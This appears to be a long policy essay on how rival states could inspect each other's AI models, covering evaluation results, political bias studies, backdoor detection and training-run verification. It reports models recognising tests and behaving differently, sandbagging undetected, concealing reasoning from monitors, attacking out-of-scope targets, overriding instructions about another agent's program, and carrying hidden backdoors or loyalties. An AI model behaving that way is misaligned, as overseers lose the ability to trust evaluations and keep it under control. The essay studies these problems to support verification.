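In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. This time it gave a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model goes along with in its answers. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was about the same as R1-0528's. CAISI had enlarged the set of questions since the DeepSeek report, so Kimi's 26% is not directly comparable with V3.1's 12%.

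CAISI's next three reports contain no political score at all.

| Model | Published | Political narratives | Security or safeguards | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | No | No | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK) | July 2026 | No | Yes | Cyber only |

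The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only capability and cost, but it shows why an outside tester should choose the questions. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 looked about two months behind the leading American models. On CAISI's own benchmarks, which were fixed in advance and kept partly private, it was about eight months behind. A developer that picked its own tests of restraint or obedience could make its model look better in the same way.

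In the GLM-5.2 report, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on the model succeeded, although an automated search for tailored attacks succeeded against it sooner than against the closed American models. Susceptibility to hijacking is therefore not a fixed trait of Chinese models. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build a working software exploit step by step. An inspector who only asked it questions would have overestimated how cautious it was.

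CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work. The testers ran only some of their cyber evaluations because of how the model was hosted. UK AISI's separate work on Chinese models also focuses on cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the most capable closed models.

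In September 2026, CAISI published another cyber assessment, of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, also report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Irregular, a private security firm, found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That finding is closer to what a rival would want to know about control.

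The missing political scores matter because people in Washington credit CAISI with findings it hasn't published. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 essay by a former State Department official, states that CAISI has found ideological alignment deepening with every new Chinese model. The published reports don't support this. Kimi K2 Thinking matched an older DeepSeek model's alignment in Chinese and was less aligned in English, and the three later reports didn't measure alignment. None of the five reports measured whether a model accepts shutdown or shows restraint in a crisis.

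### Chinese tests of Chinese and American models

Chinese institutes test American models too, mostly for dangers that both governments would recognise. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, runs a monitoring platform that covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* presents the platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025. The platform tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, but not political slant. Concordia rated the GPT and Claude families as stable and low-risk.

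A good mark for American models means more from a Chinese organisation than from CAISI, since the Chinese organisation has no patriotic reason to award it. Concordia's assessments of models in general have become less reassuring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists a May 2026 update on safety against loss of control, which had stagnated while safeguards against misuse improved. By August the risk indices on Concordia's platform had risen severalfold.

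The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which developed a risk framework with Concordia, has tested models from both countries for strategic deception, self-replication and collusion, among other dangers. It sorts the results into green, yellow and red zones, and in an early round no model reached red.

Fangcun's test of DeepSeek is informative for a similar reason. Fangcun is a Chinese group, and it published unflattering results about one of China's best-known companies. It ran 34 evaluations without funding or special access from DeepSeek. DeepSeek's new model did better than its predecessors on several, including scenarios about blackmail. But during one long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told not to interfere with that program.

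### Do models carry their country's outlook?

There is strong evidence that Chinese models reflect official views on subjects that the Chinese government controls closely. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a Slovak think tank on Asia, tested whether the pattern extends to questions about other countries. The researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities, on topics ranging from cuisine to human rights. Anthropic's Claude then scored how far content about China had displaced content about the country in question. For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to the achievements of the Chinese Communist Party.

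China substantially displaced the other country in 24% of English answers and 59% of Mandarin answers on the ten most sensitive topics. The topic triggered this, rather than the country's relations with Beijing.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The four models answer differently even though their developers are all Chinese and subject to the same national rules, so a model's country of origin doesn't determine how it will answer. Even Qwen follows the official line on some topics. On the question about each country's policy towards Taiwan, 86% of its English answers failed, the worst result of the four.

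These figures are rough. CEIAS asked each question once per language and used a single AI grader. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes questions to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. The models might behave differently when run from downloaded weights.

Other studies found bias in the same direction. CEIAS summarises a 2026 study in PNAS Nexus in which Chinese models refused 30 to 60% of 145 politically sensitive questions, while Western models refused 0 to 3%. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with an OpenAI model and found slanted content even in answers about culture and lifestyle. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. Those developers may not have tried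 hard enough, since retraining Qwen for professional work greatly changed its political neutrality score.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's answers depend on the language of the prompt. CAISI and CEIAS found large gaps between Chinese and English, but *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which put over 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots, found English, French and Japanese answers almost identical to the Mandarin ones. The filters that companies add to finished chatbots might explain these conflicting results, because a filter can block a topic in every language. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that DeepSeek repeated false claims 30% of the time in English and 50% in Mandarin. Three chatbots from outside China had even wider gaps, while ChatGPT and Gemini did worse in English.

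Training data probably accounts for part of the language effect. Chinese-language text contains a lot of state media, and Western commercial models also describe China's institutions and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese. An inspector who tests a Chinese model in Mandarin and an American one in English may therefore end up measuring the difference between two languages.

Results also depend on how the questions are worded and which version of the model is tested, so each result needs a version number and a date. The Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025) reports that, without any advanced jailbreak, R1 called Xi a dictator and criticised Beijing's conduct in Hong Kong and Xinjiang. Yet China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that a later version, R1-0528, often answered sensitive questions with political slogans, whereas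 earlier versions of R1 had tried to answer in some depth where possible.

Outside political topics, a model's nationality is a poor guide to how it behaves. On crisis decisions, CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* found that DeepSeek leaned towards escalation, but so did Google's Gemini and a small Llama model. More troublingly, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject, such as use in Tibet. Testing the outputs can't show whether this was deliberate sabotage or a side effect of political training, because either could produce the same results.

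### Whose politics decide what counts as bias?

Every political score in these studies depends on which statements the evaluators count as propaganda. CAISI had to list the Chinese Communist Party's narratives and judge which were inaccurate. It published no matching score for narratives the US government favours, so American models were likely to score well. A Chinese institute could list official American positions and might well find that GPT-5 echoes more of them than DeepSeek does.

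American officials have made the suspicion worse by how they have used the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* reports that a congressman cited the report in support of a ban on DeepSeek on government devices. The Just Security essay recommends restricting Chinese models on the basis of test results, and also going on the offensive against Chinese developers. Chinese editors at Huxiu, in turn, told readers that *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a translation of an American think tank's report on the dangers of Chinese AI, did not represent objective fact.

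Anyone who distrusts a test can rerun it if the tester publishes the questions and the grading guide. A Chinese institute, for example, could put CAISI's questions to the same weights and use its own graders. If Kimi K2 Thinking didn't give the answers that CAISI reported, the institute could prove it. Rerunning a test won't show that the questions were fair, but a critic can write a second set and put both sets to both countries' models.

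Separating what a model does from whether it should do it also helps. Beijing and Washington disagree about Taiwan, but they could agree that a model calls it part of China in 95% of its answers. An inspecting state mostly needs facts like this. Estmark can count how often Lantern proposes crossing a disputed border without sharing Norvia's view of that border. Tests of control are even less political, because two governments can agree on whether shutdown software is running.

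But once questions are public, a developer can train a model to pass them, either on purpose or by accident if the questions end up in its training data. CAISI keeps its current hijacking and safeguard tests private, so outsiders have to take those results partly on trust. Testers could publish each set of questions after using it and write a new one for the next model. Rivals could then check the old results, and no developer could prepare for the new questions, though scores would be harder to compare from year to year. Joint testing might also reduce distrust.

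### What a clean record proves

The House committees' report warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Statistics puts a number on part of this problem. Suppose Estmark tests Lantern n times and never sees it fail. If Lantern's true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Estmark can look for the failure rate at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

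(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If people use the system ten million times a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures a day, though the true number might be zero. Estmark would need 30 million clean runs to lower the bound to one failure a day.

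The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If Estmark wrote only 30 scenarios and ran each one 100 times, and Lantern nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, then Estmark has in effect about 30 independent runs rather than 3,000, and the bound is closer to 10%. Grading errors also raise the bound. If the grader misses three failures in ten, 3,000 independent runs that appear clean give a bound of about 0.14%.

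The most important assumption is that the test situations resemble real use. Suppose one in a million of Lantern's tasks comes during a real crisis with a deadline, and Lantern always drops the de-escalation option in those crises. If Estmark picked 3,000 situations at random from Lantern's ordinary work, the chance of including any such crisis would be about 0.3%. Lantern would almost certainly pass, and its overall failure rate would be tiny, even though it fails in every crisis, where failure matters most.

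Estmark can deal with this by staging crises. The 3/n bound then describes staged crises, and it applies to real ones only if Lantern can't distinguish the two or behaves the same when it can. Fangcun cautioned that DeepSeek's model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

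## How could good behaviour be faked, and would inspection reveal it?

Even a well-designed test can mislead a government about how a rival's model will behave. Norvia could give Estmark a better-behaved model to inspect in place of Lantern, or retrain Lantern after the inspection. Lantern itself might behave better under test than in use, or contain a backdoor or a hidden loyalty.

Most of these can happen without a dishonest government.

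| What misleads the inspector | Possible without a dishonest government? | Can the declared model's weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Show model | No | No, they are the wrong weights |
| Better behaviour under test | Yes, as a side effect of training | Sometimes |
| Backdoor | Yes, if an outsider or employee plants it | Sometimes |
| Hidden loyalty | Yes, if it serves a faction or a third country | Sometimes |
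| Values altered after the check | Yes, through a routine update | No |

A model can learn to behave well for its examiners without anyone intending it. If graders penalise every misdeed they notice during training, the model may learn to avoid misdeeds only where a grader would notice. Outsiders can also plant backdoors through the training data. Screening may miss harmful data, since Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

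A hidden loyalty might serve Norvia's president against its parliament, and many of Norvia's own officials would then want Estmark's inspectors to find it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites earlier work that treats secret loyalties to leaders as a risk factor for coups.

### Models that recognise a test

Developers report evaluation awareness in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent real emergencies (Willison, 2025). The tests put the model in exotic situations where it could commit blackmail or frame someone for a crime, and the model often remarked that the situation looked like a test. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called such awareness "significant, and not always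 verbalized", so counting a model's remarks underestimates it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how a model's awareness of being tested can make a good result hard to interpret. Apollo Research, an outside tester, gave the model a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo, which had three days for its testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

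In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three American companies did better than that company's older models. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, so these scores don't show how often awareness of being tested affects behaviour.

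*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research lab Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chow adds that the DeepSeek model's reasoning described a scenario as probably fictional.

A simple model shows how much a clean record is still worth. Suppose Lantern drops the de-escalation option in a share f of the crises it believes are real. Suppose it also recognises a share r of staged crises, and behaves perfectly in those. The chance that it passes n independent staged crises is

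(1 − (1 − r) × f)ⁿ

Let f be 0.5 and n be 100, and assume a sincere Lantern always passes. An insincere Lantern that recognises 95% of staged crises has an 8% chance of passing all 100, so a perfect record would raise Estmark's confidence that Lantern is sincere from 50% to 93%. One that recognises 99% has a 61% chance of passing them all, and the same record would raise Estmark's confidence only to 62%. The tests therefore don't have to fool Lantern every time, but fooling it 1% of the time is too little for 100 tests to give Estmark much evidence.

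The model above assumes that Lantern behaves better when it recognises a test, but real AI systems don't always do so. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that told two Claude models a task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Fable 5.2 fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while cheating by the slightly older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative.

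In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect explanations shifted its success rate in opposite directions. So a model that misreads the purpose of a test may look worse than it is.

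Failures are therefore hard to interpret as well. UK AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges, and the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI couldn't tell how much this had influenced its behaviour. The same difficulty arises with Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's interpretability tools linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the choices better or worse.

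A promising remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra continue each one with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios. When another model was asked to pick the genuine continuation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. To copy this method, Estmark would need records of how Norvia's general staff uses Lantern, which Norvia would guard more closely than almost anything else about the model.

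Inspectors could also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But OpenAI found that the reasoning of its Astra model is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, and that when told to underperform on purpose, Astra could do so undetected. The company admits, in a statement quoted by the AI news site Transformer, that it would probably fail to catch the model doing this covertly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks that model among the best the company has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

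### Why random testing misses a rare trigger

A backdoored model needs no ability to recognise tests, because its trigger can be so rare that testers never hit on it.

Suppose the trigger is one particular phrase of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible phrases is

50,000³ = 125,000,000,000,000

Trying every three-word phrase would take about four years at a million phrases a second. Estmark could speed this up by packing a thousand phrases into each prompt, but Norvia could add a fourth word to the trigger and multiply the count by 50,000. The trigger might also be a combination of circumstances rather than a phrase, like the signs of American software in Banerjee and Aarne's example, and nobody can list every such combination.

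If Estmark ran 30 million tests, each with one random three-word phrase, its chance of hitting the trigger even once would be about one in four million. It would almost certainly see no failures, and the 3/n bound would correctly put Lantern's failure rate on random phrases below one in ten million. But that bound doesn't apply to phrases chosen by whoever planted the backdoor, because they don't choose at random.

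A model's own output doesn't reveal much either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model with a planted backdoor related to Harry Potter. The researchers let the model produce 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that text would not have triggered it. The researchers could make the backdoor stand out by comparing the suspect model with another model, which outsiders can't do through an ordinary chat service.

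### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some models can contain backdoors that even a cleverer search would not find. The paper studies classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits.

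They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. In symbols, for every efficient test D,

|Pr[D flags the backdoored model] − Pr[D flags the honest model]| ≈ 0

A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The difference can be nonzero, but it must be too small for any efficient test to detect. A clean result therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which means it gives an inspector almost no evidence.

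The theorem has two parts, and they assume different things about the inspector.

The more general result covers inspectors who can only query the model. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ. A signature is easy to produce with the key but practically impossible to forge without it, and the same is true of an input that triggers the backdoor. Even someone who has seen several of these inputs can't make a new one.

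The other part covers inspectors who also have the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability in this case for only two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, on lattices and on hidden structure in random data, are too hard to solve efficiently. The dishonest trainer uses exactly the prescribed data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. So a proof that Norvia ran the declared training program on the declared data would not rule out such a backdoor unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from.

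The theorem doesn't rule out successful inspection. Its stronger part doesn't cover large language models, which are far more complicated than the two kinds of model it does cover. Its more general part doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will stay hidden from an inspector who can examine the model's internals for the added machinery. Inspectors might also disarm a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to inputs can do this, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs. Proving that a backdoor can exist also doesn't establish how likely Norvia is to have planted one.

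Other work shows limits to what an outsider can achieve by poisoning training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who influences a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, an inspector with equally many labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, could repeat the training and recover the rule for recognising it. The attacker therefore could not use this method to plant a rule too hard for the inspector to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, every effective backdoor could be recovered.

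This reassures Norvia more than Estmark. Norvia controls the training of its own models, so it could choose the random numbers or write to the weights directly, and Kaneko's result covers neither case. Inspectors also rarely have triggers to learn from, though they might get some after an incident or from a defector.

### What access to the weights adds

Besides testing the model unobserved, an inspector who has the weights can choose its standing instructions, write the first words of its answer, or have it continue raw text outside the chat format. A public chat service may allow none of this. Having the weights also lets researchers interfere with a model's awareness of tests. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which suppressing or strengthening the internal signals connected with recognising a test changed safety-relevant behaviour. If Lantern's restraint disappeared when Estmark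 suppressed those signals, Estmark would have good reason to worry.

The best-known trial of such an inspection took place in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to secretly pursue whatever it believed the scoring model used in preference training would reward, even if users didn't want it. For example, it had learned that the scoring model gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it.

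The three teams with the weights and the training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The successful teams studied the model's internal features, provoked it into behaving in revealing ways and searched the training data. Because all three had both the weights and the data, the game doesn't show which mattered more. Four teams is also a very small sample, and a skilled team with poor access might do better another time. But *AuditBench* cites a second game, also from 2025, in which teams limited to questioning failed to identify models that were underperforming on purpose.

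Human teams can't repeat a test once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI investigators. *AuditBench* provides 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to disclose it. One is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. The investigator, a small Claude model, questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the tested model to continue as raw text, raised this to 58.0%.

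Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect model. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Looking inside the model helped in particular cases. With conversation alone, the investigator found one group's planted bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts raised this to 8, and another that describes the activity in ordinary language raised it to 14. Two tools that only generated varied prompts did slightly better, at 15. A tool that steered the suspect models towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%. This was partly because the steered models claimed to have faults they didn't have, which an inspecting state could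 easily mistake for proof.

Hidden loyalties may be harder to find than most of these behaviours. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to favour one politician under narrow conditions and behave normally otherwise. Auditors who could only question the models found nothing unless they knew which politician was favoured, even if they knew the condition that activated the loyalty. Those who knew the politician still found the loyalty at low rates. If Estmark were checking a model it had bought from Norvia, it would at least know to look for a loyalty to Norvia. A loyalty to an unknown third party would be much harder to find.

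Searching the training data worked better. An AI monitor that rated samples of the data found poisoned examples even when they were a small share of it, although its precision fell as the share shrank. Inspectors should therefore ask for training data as well as weights, but a dishonest Norvia would hand over a clean dataset. Lamerton and Roger's method is better suited to an honest developer checking whether an outsider or an employee has tampered with its data.

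### Scanners and false alarms

Some tools search specifically for backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that gets a suspect model to reproduce some of its memorised training data, then ranks recurring phrases as possible triggers. Its users don't need to know the trigger or what the backdoor does beforehand. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a simple backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. For a more varied backdoor, which made models write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested. The largest model had 14 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of the leading systems.

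If any backdoor in Lantern were like the simple ones in that trial, a clean scan would be about eight times as likely from a clean model as from a backdoored one, and would raise Estmark's confidence that Lantern is clean from 50% to 89%. But if Norvia's engineers had studied the scanner and could evade it nine times in ten, the same scan would raise that confidence to only about 53%. The scanner also relies on extracting training data from the model, and the Harry Potter experiment suggests that very little can be extracted from some models.

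False alarms matter between rivals because an accusation may end the inspections or start a crisis. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that a scanner's alarms are reliable, since a scanner with a false-alarm rate as high as 21% would have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. Suppose one model in 20 has a backdoor, and the scanner detects 88% of those but flags 21% of clean models. Then only about 18% of its alarms would be correct.

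*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another scanner, which examines how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights. The original version flagged 2 of 6 clean models, because the researchers had trained those two with smaller adjustments at each step than the models they had used to set the alarm threshold. A corrected version cleared both and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that trial. The models were small, and the threshold for one model family was set using a single clean example. Estmark wouldn't know Norvia's training recipe in advance, so it could make the same mistake and wrongly accuse Norvia.

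The same work treats identifying a backdoor's trigger as the hard problem and detecting the backdoor as the easier one. Estmark's inspectors might therefore be fairly sure that something is wrong with Lantern but have no example of bad behaviour to show Norvia or anyone else.

Interpretability tools work best when the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a fixed trigger. Certain internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple monitors of internal activity detected almost every time that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, even when they were built without knowledge of the trigger. Such a monitor could catch Lantern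 only if it were running when the trigger appeared, so it would be more useful as a permanent alarm on Norvia's own machines than during a two-week inspection.

All these rates come from backdoors and loyalties that researchers planted as tests, mostly by briefly fine-tuning an existing model. *AuditBench* warns that such training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, so its test models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour developed more diffusely. A state would also have more time and money than an academic team, and could keep revising its deception until every published scanner missed it. However, a loyalty that affects many decisions gives inspectors more chances to notice it than a backdoor triggered by a single phrase, so a state has to trade usefulness against secrecy. Nobody has published a trial against a government's best effort, and the detection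 rates above are better read as upper limits.

### What inspection costs the inspected state

Most of the stronger methods require access to the weights, and anyone who has the weights can copy the model. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of Qwen3.5-397B takes up about 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Estmark could use the copy for its own purposes or remove its refusals with cheap fine-tuning. It could also test the copy on thousands of imagined crises to learn what advice Norvia's officers were likely to receive, or to find wording that would mislead Lantern in a real crisis. The training data could be just as sensitive if it included war plans or intelligence reports.

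Developers already restrict access to model weights within their own companies. OpenAI encrypts the saved copies of GPT-6 Astra and limits which employees can reach them. A Chinese company that has published a model's weights gives up nothing more by letting an American inspector study them, but an American company with a closed model would give away its main asset by allowing a Chinese inspection. Both governments would have the same reason to refuse inspections of their military models.

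Norvia may suspect Estmark's inspectors of spying, as states have long suspected weapons inspectors. It could keep the weights on its own premises and let Estmark run approved tests there, or use methods that prove facts about a model without revealing it. Until such arrangements exist, Estmark can learn little from a refusal. If an honest Norvia would refuse to open Lantern 80% of the time and a dishonest one 95% of the time, a refusal lowers Estmark's confidence that Norvia is honest from 50% to about 46%.

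## Can a state prove how a model was trained and which model is running?

Norvia may refuse to hand over Lantern's weights but still want Estmark to believe that training followed the declared recipe (the second claim) and that the general staff runs the model the inspectors examined (the fourth). Cryptography can help with both without revealing the model. The basic tool is a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash, so Norvia commits itself to a file by sending Estmark its hash. Norvia can then keep the contents secret and still prove, years later, that it hasn't altered them.

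### Committing to a training run

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit described how a developer could use such commitments to prove how it had trained a model. Harack and colleagues and Baker and colleagues both build on that idea. A scheme along their lines would work roughly like this:

1. Before training, Norvia hashes its training data, code and settings and sends Estmark the hashes.
2. The two states jointly generate the random numbers that set the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Each can pick a number, send its hash, and reveal the number only after receiving the other's hash. They then combine the two.
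3. During training, Norvia regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment, and sends Estmark its hash.
4. After training, Estmark picks some stretches between neighbouring checkpoints at random.
5. Norvia takes the files for those stretches to a computing facility that both states trust. Machines there confirm that the files match the hashes, repeat the training from the earlier checkpoint and compare the result with the later one.
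6. Only the verdict leaves the facility, and the machines delete Norvia's files.

Norvia has to send the hashes before it learns which stretches Estmark will pick, so it can't clean up only those. The joint random numbers matter because a dishonest trainer can hide some backdoors by tampering with the random numbers alone. But the data can't be put in a fixed, shuffled order when the model generates its own training data as it goes, as in much reinforcement learning.

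### What random checks can catch

Let f be the share of stretches in which Norvia did something other than what it declared, and s the number of stretches that Estmark has recomputed. If recomputing an altered stretch always exposes it, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ˢ

With f = 1% and s = 300, the chance is about 95%. The length of the training run hardly affects this. In a run of 100,000 stretches, 300 checks would repeat only 0.3% of the computing.

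But Norvia may not need to alter 1% of the stretches. The 250 malicious documents that can be enough to plant a backdoor would fit easily into one stretch. If Norvia altered one stretch in 100,000, 300 checks would give Estmark a 0.3% chance of finding it, and a clean result would barely change Estmark's confidence. For a 95% chance, Estmark would need 95,000 stretches recomputed, which would take nearly as much computation as training Lantern again.

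Estmark can improve its chances by concentrating its checks on fine-tuning, which does much to shape a model's dispositions but can use little computing. Suppose fine-tuning takes up 1,000 of the 100,000 stretches, and Norvia has altered 100 of those 1,000. If Estmark spreads 300 checks over the whole run, it has a 26% chance of catching the change. If it makes all 300 within fine-tuning, it is practically certain to catch it. Estmark could also ask for the whole of fine-tuning to be repeated. The final run that retrained Qwen3.5-397B cost under $450,000 in computing, and a defence ministry could easily afford to pay that twice.

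Repeating all of pretraining would take far more compute, but some tests need little enough to be run on every stretch of training. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the weights never jump abruptly and that each checkpoint has memorised the most recent training data. A few hundred altered documents might still pass both tests.

All this assumes Norvia's declaration is false. If Norvia includes the malicious documents in the data it commits to, every stretch of training will reproduce perfectly, and only a search of the data could find the documents.

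### Forged records

Norvia could also train Lantern in secret and invent a training history for it, for example by splicing together pieces of two different training runs. Random checks would almost certainly miss the join, because it is the only part that would fail to reproduce when rerun. The test for abrupt jumps therefore has to cover every stretch of the history.

A cleverer forgery uses a fake training program that copies finished weights Norvia has hidden in the data. When the trusted machines rerun the program, they get exactly the declared result. To rule this out, Estmark would have to check that the code has the structure of real training, in which the data can change the weights only through the model's measured errors.

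Baker and colleagues list many more such constraints but say it is unclear which would be enough. Researchers have tested them only to a limited extent, and no one has proved that a state couldn't invent a new forgery.

An honest record may also fail to reproduce exactly. Chips can do the same sums in a slightly different order and get slightly different results, which build up over a long calculation. Estmark would have to tolerate some mismatch, and a cheater could try to hide within that tolerance. In some training experiments, these differences were small compared with those caused by cheating. Making a finished model's answers repeatable appears to add little overhead, but Harack and colleagues warn that highly reproducible training may not yet be possible on the leading chips.

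### How the specification enters the record

A training record can show directly that the developer followed the published specification only if that text was part of the computation.

Sometimes the text is one of the input files, as when an AI system grades answers by consulting written principles. Anthropic uses its constitution this way. The trusted machines can check that this file matches the published document word for word, which would also support the first claim, that the published document is the one used.

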